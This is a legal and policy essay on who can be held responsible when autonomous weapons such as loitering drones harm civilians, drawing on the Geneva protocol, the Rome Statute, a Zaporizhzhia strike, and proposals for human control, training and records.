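A decisive experiment would ask serving officers to plan attacks on fuel tanks in a simulated town. The researchers would randomly assign each officer to one of four ways of giving instructions. The first group would mark each tank on a map, the second would choose example pictures to train the software, the third would set a dial between "protect civilians" and "destroy fuel", and the fourth would write the order in their own words. Half of each group would be led to believe that a human unit would carry out the attack, and the other half that software would.

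The researchers would then run every instruction through the same simulation and compare how many civilian deaths each would be expected to cause. This would avoid the weakness of the dice experiments, in which a single step on the dial counted as cheating. It would also show whether officers accept more deaths when they do not have to name the targets. To make the decision feel serious, the researchers could borrow from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which reminded participants that children might suffer and die if they made a mistake in a simulated drone strike.

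A further comparison would separate deniability from simple ignorance. Half of the officers using the dial would see the expected number of deaths at each setting, and the other half would see it only if they pressed a button. If officers in the second group chose deadlier settings and did not press the button, they would be using the dial to avoid knowing. If both groups chose options with more expected deaths than the officers who marked each tank did, the dial would be the cause, perhaps because people tend to compromise between its two ends.

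The experiment would need about 140 officers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent in the share who choose a plan that needlessly endangers civilians. Each group would be about four times the size of the entire Brussels experiment on deadlines.

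## Who can be held responsible in law

An officer's legal duties remain the same when software chooses the target, though she may feel less responsible for the attack. Most of these duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 sets out the precautions that people who plan or decide on an attack must take. Failing to take these precautions can make a state liable but is not in itself an international crime, as Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. To convict an officer, a prosecutor must also prove what that officer intended or knew.

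### Precautions before the launch

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call off the attack if this becomes apparent later. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking account of military and humanitarian considerations. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

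An officer who launches a weapon without a radio link has to do all her checking before the launch, while the operator of a piloted drone can keep checking until the last seconds. The ICRC argues that in law the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because only people can make the legal judgments and activation is their last chance to do so. Some existing rules on landmines likewise apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but if it began only when the weapon found a target, no person would be able to perform the attacker's legal duties.

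In the ICRC's view, the officer must judge whether each strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. If the district contains forty fuel tanks, she has to be satisfied that striking any of them would be lawful throughout the hour, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. If she is not satisfied about the tank behind the flats, she has to reduce the area, shorten the time or use another weapon. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it.

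She also cannot argue that her choice of weapon made a precaution impossible. If a piloted drone could have done the job and its pilot would have seen the families, the rules may require her to use one. In Zaporizhzhia, this would depend partly on Ukrainian jamming. If jamming would have brought down any drone that relied on radio, using a piloted drone was not a feasible precaution, but attacking at a quieter hour or choosing another target might have been.

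Some lawyers read Article 57 less strictly. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that the law does not currently require human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. If so, an army could rely more on software checks. But the people planning the attack would still have to take feasible precautions, including finding out whether those checks were good enough.

It is much harder to verify that a gas station is a military objective than that a battle tank is. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A battle tank almost always meets this test. A propane tank at a gas station usually meets it only while the enemy is using it for military purposes or intends to, and in case of doubt attackers must presume it is civilian.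 Software can learn to recognise a propane tank, but not to find out who buys the gas. The operators in Zaporizhzhia needed that information before the launch, and it had to remain true until the drone arrived.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it. To reduce the risk of such strikes, the ICRC wants any new treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

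### Intent, knowledge and risk

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge, unless the rules for a particular crime differ. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. According to Spadaro, the ICC's appeal judges have interpreted being aware of a future event as being virtually certain that it will occur.

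Additional Protocol I lists making civilians the object of an attack among its serious crimes. The attacker must have acted "wilfully", and the attack must have caused death or serious injury. In its commentary on the protocol, the ICRC interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, so a reckless commander might be guilty under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

| The commander's state of mind | Enough under the Rome Statute? | Enough for "wilfully" in the protocol? |
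|---|---|---|
| She wants to kill the people beside the tank | Yes | Yes |
| She wants only the tank, but is virtually certain that people will die | Yes | Yes |
| She thinks people may die and accepts that outcome (*dolus eventualis*) | Disputed | Yes |
| She sees an unjustified risk and takes it, hoping nobody will be there (recklessness) | No | Yes, on the ICRC's reading |
| She never thinks about the people, though she should have (negligence) | No | No |

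The table covers only the mental element. A commander who foresees deaths may still be innocent if her target was lawful and the deaths were not excessive.

Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, expects many of the hard cases to involve risk-taking. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), she describes an operator who realises that civilians are mixed in with military targets, dismisses the risk and lets the attack proceed. In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), she argues that the war crime of attacking civilians should cover knowingly accepting such a risk. But she concludes that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases, because working with the machine changes what operators know and notice, and they cannot knowingly accept a risk they have not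 noticed.

The broader reading, which includes recklessness, has some support in case law. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) traces it, for attacks on civilians, to the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded troops besieging Sarajevo. The argument for it is that someone who recklessly risks other people's lives should not escape responsibility because she hoped no one would be harmed. But all commanders take risks with civilian lives, and the law permits many of them, so a recklessness standard must separate justified risks from unjustified ones.

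*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) identifies two further disputes about recklessness. The first is whether the commander must herself have thought the risk substantial, or need only have seen a risk that a court considers substantial. This matters because a danger that would appal a civilian judge may seem routine to soldiers. The second, which philosophers also debate, is how precisely she must have foreseen the harm. If foreseeing a general risk to civilians is enough, convictions will be much easier, since anyone who sends a weapon into a city knows that it might kill somebody.

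Another gap is that neither treaty makes every indiscriminate attack a crime, even though the laws of war prohibit attacks that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Bo thinks using autonomous weapons is more likely to violate this ban than the one on deliberately attacking civilians. International courts have dealt with the gap by prosecuting indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the ICC did in its case against the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda. Bo finds this awkward, because a person who fires without aiming properly has a different state of mind from one who aims at civilians.

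### Three versions of the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia has not joined the ICC, but Ukraine has, so the court can try Russians for crimes committed on Ukrainian territory. What the Russian commander knew is not public. Suppose first that he had good reason to believe the gas station was fuelling military vehicles, which would make its propane tanks a lawful target.

In the first version, he knew that civilians were sheltering beside the fuel tanks, so he was virtually certain that they would die, which satisfies Article 30. If he chose the station in order to kill them, he is plainly guilty. If he wanted only to destroy the fuel, the prosecutor must show that he knew the deaths would be clearly excessive. That would be fairly easy if he expected to kill thirty people to destroy one half-empty tank, and difficult if he expected to kill three and cripple a brigade.

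Under the Rome Statute, the crime is launching or directing the attack, so it hardly matters that the drone hit a wall before reaching the tanks. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, requires death or serious injury. The defendant's lawyers could argue that the deaths were an accident he had not foreseen, but he expected the same drone to kill people at the same place, so this argument should probably fail.

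In the second version, he did not know of any civilians beside the tanks, but he knew that the drones missed their targets one time in ten. A 10 percent chance is far below virtual certainty, so he would probably be acquitted at the ICC. Acquittal is less likely if he launched many drones. With six, if failures are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. With fifty, it is over 99 percent, and a prosecutor could then argue that he was virtually certain at least one drone would miss.

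The argument has two weaknesses. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack, and each still has a 10 percent chance of missing. A miss also may not kill anyone, since the drone may come down in an empty field. The prosecutor would have to show how likely a miss over this part of the city was to kill someone.

On the broader reading of "wilfully", a court could convict the commander for taking the one-in-ten risk if it was unjustified. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that states have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and that a rate measured on one set of data may not hold in new conditions. Where the weapon is used also matters. In a judgment quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a legal database, judges described home-made mortars fired at Stari Vitez, in Bosnia, as "blind weapons",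 likely to hit non-military targets because of their irregular flight. If the commander kept sending erratic drones into a crowded district, a court might infer that he was willing to hit whatever was there.

In the third version, he had no warning. The drone had performed well in realistic trials, nobody had reported a crash, and he had checked the area as well as he could. He is not guilty of a war crime on either reading. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, compares such cases to a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is not a criminal, and neither is one who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller concludes that the responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

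Bo objects that we should not be content with the existing gap, and that calling an event a mistake can hide failures throughout an organisation. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because good statistics on soldiers' errors are lacking. Both have a point. Heller is right that this commander should go free, but that does not explain why nobody warned him. If a test team had seen the drone hit walls and an official had kept the results from the commander, the official would be at fault.

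If, contrary to the assumption so far, the gas station served only civilians and the commander knew it, he intentionally directed an attack against a civilian object and is guilty in all three versions. The prosecutor would not need to prove anything about error rates or people sheltering nearby. The commander's best defence would be that he honestly believed the station had a military use. On the facts reported so far, this charge is the most promising, because the operators deliberately sent the drone to that station.

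### Operators and engineers

Both treaties describe these crimes as acts, so it is unclear whether they cover an operator who watches an attack and fails to stop it. Many national legal systems punish a failure to act in the same way as an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I tells states to repress serious breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute's drafters deleted a general clause on failures to act, and Bo reports that scholars therefore disagree about whether the ICC could convict. In any legal system, the operator must have been able to do what the law required. If she had five seconds to examine an attack that needed twenty, she has a strong defence. The question does not arise in Zaporizhzhia, because no operator could have recalled the drone.

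Convicting an engineer is harder still. Spadaro explains that a prosecutor would have to prove a guilty mind and connect the engineer's work to both the armed conflict and the particular crime. An engineer who wrote a target profile in peacetime, for a customer that went to war three years later, may fall outside the law of war crimes. One who programmed a drone to seek out apartment blocks while the war was under way would be much easier to prosecute.

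### Superior responsibility

If prosecutors cannot prove that a leader took part in a crime, they often turn to superior responsibility. They must show that she had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime, that she knew or had reason to know about it, and that she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if she should have known about the crime, even if she did not. The rule is tempting for autonomous weapons because it is much easier to prove that a commander should have known her weapon was dangerous than that she intended the deaths.

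Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) want to extend command responsibility to cover the acts of autonomous weapons. They argue that a commander controls such a weapon much as she controls soldiers, because she can direct, restrict, withdraw or replace it. The weapon has no guilty mind, but they think performing the outward act of a crime, such as attacking civilians, is enough. They draw support from cases of diminished mental capacity. A soldier who kills while seriously mentally ill may escape conviction, yet on one view his superior can still be guilty of failing to prevent the killing.

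Spadaro rejects the argument that an autonomous weapon can be a commander's subordinate. A commander can also direct, restrict and withdraw a howitzer, but nobody calls it her subordinate. Effective control means being able to prevent crimes, punish them or refer them to the authorities. When the ICC tried the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, its judges considered factors such as whether he could promote, discipline or investigate his men. A commander cannot discipline a drone or send it for trial, so she could not fulfil the duty to punish. Spadaro also rejects the comparison with a mentally ill soldier, because his illness makes him an exception to the general rule that soldiers can form criminal intentions, whereas no machine can form one.

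Her conclusion seems right. Extending the rule would let a court convict a commander of a war crime for being careless with a piece of equipment. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor whom Spadaro quotes, thinks it would be "unjust" to punish commanders for actions they can "neither predict nor punish". A commander can already be convicted for failing to learn what her soldiers were doing, but in that case somebody under her command has committed a crime.

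The need for an underlying crime also protects the superiors of human operators. If a drone does something its operator could not have expected, the operator has no criminal intent, so there is no crime for which his superior can be held responsible. When operators know little about their weapons, senior officers may therefore be safer from criminal liability too.

Spadaro nevertheless thinks the rule is a useful guide to what superiors should do. They should make sure operators understand how the weapon works, how it can fail and how to switch it off. They need to understand it well enough themselves to judge whether its use is lawful. They can limit where and when it operates, and they should obtain reports on its attacks to find out about problems.

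Reports of earlier malfunctions can change a superior's legal position. Suppose a drone unexpectedly flies into a block of flats on Monday. Neither the operator nor the brigade commander may be guilty of anything, but both now know that the drone can malfunction this way. If the operator launches the same type of drone over the same district on Tuesday, and a court finds that he had the state of mind required for a war crime, the brigade commander may be guilty of failing to stop him. To avoid liability, she may have to ground the drones until someone has corrected the fault. Monday's crash matters more in courts where recklessness is enough. The ICC would require the operator to be virtually certain of another crash, and one crash would hardly make him so.

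Prosecutors could instead try to treat the weapon as an innocent agent. Danaher, discussing work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Grace is the murderer, although her son did the poisoning, because she knew exactly what would happen. The doctrine does not cover a commander whose weapon does something she neither intended nor expected. If she did intend it, prosecutors hardly need the doctrine, since a weapon is a tool anyway.

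### When nobody can see what the weapon saw

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) responds to a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots". As Castellanos-Jankiewicz summarises his view, the people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for what follows, including the judgments about precautions. Existing law therefore already applies to them. It also applies to a superior who learns that people have used a weapon to commit a war crime and does nothing to hold them to account.

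Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this fails for weapons that operate out of contact. Criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but if a drone flies behind enemy lines without a communications link, nobody may be able to establish what it detected or what it was attacking, even afterwards. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He concludes that the soldier who makes a distinct, deliberate choice is becoming "an obsolete legal fiction".

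Schmitt's position is mainly about who has the duties, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's is mainly about whether anyone can enforce them, so the two conflict less than they appear to. How much the missing evidence matters depends on where the fault lay. If an officer orders an attack on the heating-oil tanks behind blocks of flats, her order is the best evidence against her, and a court does not need the drone's camera footage.

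Suppose a commander orders an attack on armoured vehicles in open country, and the weapon destroys a bus. The software may have mistaken the bus for an armoured vehicle, as it had in trials she had read about. Or the weapon may have aimed correctly at an armoured vehicle beside the bus, or fallen out of the sky. Only the first possibility suggests that she ignored a known danger. If no record survives, the court cannot rule out the other two and will have to acquit her. Her army therefore benefits if the weapon it bought keeps no record.

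Castellanos-Jankiewicz is therefore right about an important class of cases, but the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, where the drones sent nothing back, is a better example than Zaporizhzhia. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators recovered code from the wreckage, and the most serious complaint is about the decision to attack a gas station. Even near Bakhmut, somebody deliberately chose the area and ordered the launch, so calling human choice a fiction goes too far.

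Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that when a weapon acts too fast for effective supervision, as when there is no record, it may be impossible to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. He favours coactive design because it helps identify a person who knew what was happening. He does not want courts to stretch criminal law until it becomes unfair to the accused. Because prosecutions also come only after the harm, he thinks the law of state responsibility must supplement them.

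### What states owe

A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations and is attributable to it, as the acts of its armed forces are. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that these rules do not themselves require anyone to be at fault. A responsible state must stop any continuing wrongful conduct, give assurances against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation for the injury. If the Russian operators neglected a feasible precaution, Ukraine could bring a claim against Russia without showing that any of them intended to kill.

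Fault can still matter, however, because it may be part of the obligation that the state is accused of breaching. The protocol says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some lawyers think this bans only deliberate attacks, so a weapon that hits civilians by mistake would not breach it. A reckless attack may still breach the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks. Proportionality likewise depends on the harm that planners expected, not the harm that occurred. A state could therefore escape liability for a disastrous strike if its officers took every feasible precaution and expected no deaths.

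Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. A claim for breach of the laws of war usually belongs to a state, not to the dead person's family. Other states can sometimes invoke the breach if the obligation protects a common interest, but they may have little reason to. If relatives sue a foreign state in their own courts, the claim is generally blocked by state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2012 even to Italian claims over atrocities by German forces in the Second World War. If the state that launched the weapon also refuses to let its own courts hear the case, the family has no court in which to bring its claim.

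### War torts

Crootof has proposed a scheme of "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even when the attack was lawful, so no one would first have to prove a breach of the law. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order payment. Bo quotes her observation that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". Crootof also points out that faulty equipment, bad data, poor communication and users' errors compound one another. When an accident has several causes in different offices, it may be both impossible and unnecessary to find one guilty person before helping the victims.

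The scheme would do much to solve the problem of the unseen attack. A family would have to show that a particular state's weapon caused the death, but not what the weapon detected or what its commander foresaw. In Zaporizhzhia, the wreckage might be enough proof. The scheme would also give armies a financial reason to test their weapons, avoid cities and keep records that could disprove false claims.

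This incentive depends on how much the state must pay for each death. Suppose that better sensors would cost $20 million and prevent ten deaths. If the state pays $100,000 per death, the sensors would save it only $1 million, and an army that considered only money would not buy them. The state could then treat payment as permission to go on killing by mistake. It might also prefer to settle a claim quietly before anyone asked who had approved the target.

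Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside war crimes, just as a drunk driver can both go to prison and owe damages. That answers the objection in principle, but a government that has paid may find it easier to resist calls for an investigation. The proposal also does not by itself overcome immunity. States would have to agree to a court or commission that could hear the claims, and states that expect to owe large damages have less reason to agree.

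### Manufacturers' liability

A family might instead sue the weapon's manufacturer, which usually cannot claim a state's immunity. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable and objects that the text governments are considering in Geneva assigns them no responsibility. Under ordinary product law, the buyer of a defective car can often recover damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Applying such a rule to weapons would put pressure on the people who know most about how the software fails.

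Defects are harder to identify in a product designed to destroy things. If the software in Zaporizhzhia was supposed to find propane tanks at gas stations, looking for them was not a defect, and the people who specified that target were at fault. The drone's failure to avoid the building looks more like a defect, but someone would have to show that it should have performed better. Nvidia would be an unlikely defendant on the known facts, since it made a general-purpose minicomputer that somebody else built into a weapon. Whoever wrote or trained the targeting software is a better candidate, but may be a Russian developer whom Ukrainian families have no practical way to sue.

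Secrecy makes any such case difficult. The family would need the training pictures, the test results and the record of the flight. The company could withhold them as trade secrets, and the army could classify whatever was left. A court might then have to choose between dismissing a claim that may be sound and holding the company liable without hearing its full defence.

A company can also defend itself by showing that its government customer approved the design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of an American marine who drowned in a helicopter sued its maker, arguing that the escape hatch was defective. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that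 built a fuel-tank detector to the ministry's requirements could rely on a similar defence. It would lose that protection if it knew that the software confused domestic tanks with military ones and kept this from the army.

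## Proposals to keep controllers answerable

Courts and compensation schemes act only after someone has died, and they need evidence that the army may never have kept. Most proposals for keeping controllers answerable would require people to decide before launch what a weapon may do and who will explain its actions. Others would set rules for the flight or the inquiry that follows.

### Advance control directives

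*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes writing directives in advance for weapons that will be out of contact or will act too fast for anyone to keep up with. These would resemble the advance care directives that patients have written since the 1970s, which tell doctors what to do once the patient can no longer decide, for example not to use a feeding tube.

A commander would draw up an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would first rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts faster than humans can think, or speeding up an undersea vehicle that does almost nothing for long periods. The commander would then sign the directive.

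Devitt suggests that the document cover nine items. Five are the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather that suit it, the missions and limits the commander authorises, her legal obligations, and her goals and the risk she will accept. Three more are safety, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records the weapon must keep. The remaining item separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorises. Before the strike on the flats, that item would have required the team to decide who was responsible for the low match threshold.

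The directive binds the machine, which compares what it senses with the scenarios in the document and carries out only the actions specified for them. It also binds the commander, because investigators can use her signature as evidence against her. Devitt adds a condition, again from medicine. Just as a patient's directive loses its force if her doctors misled her, a commander who received only part of the facts is not morally responsible for what she signed. If the test team kept page 60 from her, investigators would question the test team instead.

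This would fix the split in knowledge that left nobody able to connect the untested software with the flats. It would take a lot of staff time, although Devitt expects later directives to go faster once an army has a library of earlier ones. It could also make operations rigid. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

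Devitt concedes that medical directives often fail, because illnesses change quickly and real cases rarely match what the patient imagined. She replies that armies can confine a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. But a battlefield changes as fast as an illness, and a weapon that cannot change its mind cannot reconsider when families arrive. A more serious problem is that a patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, and the families beside the tank never consented. A directive can establish who accepted the risk to them and on what information, but it cannot make that risk acceptable. Devitt offers the directive only as a method, and leaves the legal and ethical limits to each state.

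### Limits on targets, area, time and number

An officer can restrict what a weapon attacks, where, for how long and how many times. These limits guard against different dangers. A cap on the number of attacks, for example, limits the damage from a bad choice of area but does not correct that choice. In the earlier example of imperfect fuel-tank software, about 20 of its 29 matches across the whole district, or 69 percent, are mistakes. If the officer allows the weapon only two attacks, it can hit at most two wrong objects, but it will still make 1.4 mistaken strikes on average if it picks among its matches at random. If she also confines it to the depot with twenty other large objects, only about 4 percent of its matches are wrong, and two attacks produce fewer than 0.1 mistaken strikes on average.

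Limiting how long a weapon can search reduces the chance that civilians will move close to a target before it strikes. The newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours. If the chance of civilians coming close to a target is 5 percent in any hour, the chance over nine hours is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. Restricting the type of target addresses a separate risk by excluding objects such as gas stations, whose military use the weapon cannot check.

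A weapon allowed to search only one depot for one hour will often find nothing, and the army must then launch more weapons or accept hitting fewer targets. Officers under pressure may also loosen these limits on place and time a little with each mission.

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They argue that limits set beforehand do not amount to meaningful control unless they are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target. They are criticising the Dutch government, which had advocated control at the planning stage. Planning works for objects that the planners have already located, but much less well for targets that turn up during the flight. Where civilians are present, relying on planning leaves the state with a duty of care that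 it cannot carry out after the launch.

Wood's example of an anti-tank weapon is a fair reply for some places. An officer who keeps the weapon away from farms and building sites prevents most of its mistakes without contacting it again. Who is right depends largely on how fast the area changes. In an empty desert, a judgment about who is there may stay correct for an hour, but in a city it may be wrong within minutes.

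### Varying the control with the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that no single rule suits every weapon. They want states to adopt "if-then" rules that set one of five levels of human control, depending on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. They adapted the levels from a list by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
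|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets that planners chose beforehand, or for people and crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | For purely defensive weapons that attack objects, such as incoming shells |
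| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

Levels 1 and 2 of human control are the default. States would have to agree on each exception for a specific weapon and use, so an army could not grant itself one. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm counts in favour of the higher levels of control. At every level, a person must be able to stop an attack that is going wrong, it must be possible to hold someone criminally responsible, and a human must make the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

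The scheme deals with the responsibility gap by banning the weapons that might cause one. It would have forbidden the missions in Zaporizhzhia and near Bakhmut, because the drones in both operated at level 5.

Some cases are harder to classify. If an officer orders several missiles to destroy "that specific line of enemy tanks" and they divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini put the attack at level 1, because the officer has already chosen the targets. The British Brimstone missile can also search a set area and hit what it finds there, which they put at level 5, though they admit it is borderline. The missile's history gives their classification some support. The search mode did not fit Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. But one air force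 made that change under its own rules for one campaign, which is far from an agreement among states.

Armies would lose offensive weapons that choose their own targets in radio silence, including some that might endanger few civilians. Agreement also looks unlikely. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, an earlier report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, acknowledged that major military powers, including the United States, had opposed a binding treaty on human control.

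The levels also rank weapons by who acts last, which is a poor measure of judgment. An analyst who spends twenty seconds on each name that software suggests still counts as working at level 2 or 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent such hurried approval by requiring training, as well as designs that let operators understand the machine's data and reasons. These requirements may matter more than the levels, because an operator at level 4 who has ten minutes and understands the situation has more control than a hurried one at level 3.

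### Linking planners and designers

In one account, control operates at two levels, military planning and design, and each fails without the other. An ordinary air raid on a military compound illustrates the planning level. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the point to hit and the weather forecast. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so he never sees the compound. He flies within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself by satellite. Planners have already made nearly all the important decisions. On this view, replacing the pilot with software changes little, because both act within the plan.

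Planners also need to know how the weapon behaves, so at the design level the account includes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. Planners would join the design teams, tell the engineers what the missions require, and learn the weapon's limits before choosing it. A staff officer who had worked with the engineers would probably have known that nobody had tested the fuel-tank software near houses.

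This would take officers away from other work for years before a weapon entered service. It might also make them less willing to reject a weapon they had helped design.

The comparison with the pilot is also weaker than it looks, because the planners chose that compound and it did not move. Even according to this account, weapons that meet changing situations, particularly on the ground, are harder to control by plan. In the fuel-tank case, the planners let the software choose the tank, but they had not let the pilot choose a target. And if control belongs to an organisation as a whole, each member can again blame the others, so the army would still have to name the people responsible for the decisions at both levels.

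### Training for foresight

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, thinks a commander should not delegate an attack to a system unless she can explain when and why it is reliable. He imagines software that learned to recognise hostile behaviour in cities but is used in the countryside, where the same behaviour may be ordinary work. The software is still performing as specified, and the fault lies with the person who relied on its certificate without considering where it would be used.

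Commanders need to understand what the machine's figures mean if they are to notice such problems. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The number measures how well the picture fits the software's model. It may be useless if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor, or if fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. She proposes testing commanders' reasoning about probability and having them practise in war games with unreliable information. Developers have built a tool that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages in one military simulator, though she says it needed more work before formal testing could begin.

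This kind of training reduces controllers' ignorance, which is their best excuse. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make it a treaty obligation, citing the training obligation already in the international protocol on blinding laser weapons. The training would have to continue after the first course, because each software update can change how the weapon behaves. Filler also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that people keep their capacity for moral judgment only through practice. On her view, exercises in which the right answer is always to approve the attack would do harm, so some should require the officer to refuse.

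However, a simulation contains only the failures its makers thought of. An army could also cite an officer's training certificate to blame her for a fault that no course had covered, making her another moral crumple zone. A record of what the course left out would protect her better than the certificate.

### Asking again when circumstances change

A rule of fresh authorisation would require a weapon to stop and request authorisation again when it detects a situation unlike the one described in its order. Devitt's directive would supply the baseline for comparison. If the order was written for an empty yard and the sensors detect six people within fifty metres of the tank, the weapon would send a picture and wait. The person who replies would make a new decision with better information than the officer had at launch, and would be answerable for it.

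Waiting for an operator's answer may let a target escape, and a radio signal may reveal the weapon's position. Frequent requests also leave the operator little time to judge each one. If each weapon sends three requests an hour, an operator with ten weapons has two minutes for each request. With a hundred weapons she has twelve seconds, and her approvals will mean little. A designer can reduce the number of requests by making the weapons less sensitive to change, but the designer is then deciding how much danger to civilians justifies a request, and should have to accept responsibility for that decision in writing.

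The weapon can query its controller only about changes it can detect. Its sensors may detect people in the yard, but not that the enemy stopped using the depot yesterday. Headquarters has to assign someone to pass that information on.

### Aborting when contact is lost

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) treats lost contact as a problem about knowledge. Suppose a drone normally confirms its target with its own camera, through its operator and from intelligence reports. If the link fails, it has only the camera. It may still identify the target correctly, but its evidence may no longer justify a strike, and it may have to withdraw. If designers made withdrawal the default, an attack that began under supervision could not continue unsupervised.

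The enemy could then defeat the weapon with a jammer. That gives armies a reason to do without the radio, as the builders of the Zaporizhzhia drone did. A drone with no link can't lose contact, so the rule would also have to cover launches without a link. It could forbid them near civilians, or require such weapons to abort by themselves in certain conditions. Devitt considers a projectile that could abort if a child walked into the building it was about to hit, and thinks that preventing such harm "seems just". Aborting this way needs no radio, but an enemy who learned what triggered it could imitate the trigger.

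Aborting can also kill people. A gun that stops defending a ship when its link fails leaves the crew exposed, which is a good reason to treat defensive weapons differently, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do. A drone carrying explosives must come down somewhere after breaking off an attack, and if the attack is over a city, the officer has to choose that place before launch.

### Records

A useful record would contain the order in the officer's own words, her name, the time, and the instructions the software made from the order. It would also include the software version, the match threshold, any changes during the flight, and whatever the sensors detected. Investigators could then tell whether the officer set a bad goal, the software translated it badly, or circumstances changed too late for anyone to respond.

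The code from Zaporizhzhia that Katola describes shows how much a partial record leaves out. Investigators learned from it what the drone could recognise, but not who chose the gas station, what that person hoped to achieve, or whether anyone knew how bad the drone was at avoiding buildings.

Devitt proposes that a weapon transmit its record when contact resumes, but this would not work for a drone that destroys itself. For such weapons, the army would have to keep a copy of the order and settings at the launch site, which would preserve the human decisions but not the drone's sensor data.

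Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log can show how a system reached its output, but a person still has to answer for the result. He nevertheless thinks that machines may make commanders easier to hold to account, since human decisions under stress leave few traces. He wants tamper-resistant logs, and he wants armies to be able to attribute every accepted risk and operational shortcut to an identifiable person. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, similarly treats each person, decision and technology on the way to a strike as a point where an army can apply accountability or fail to, for instance by not recording which engineer set a threshold.

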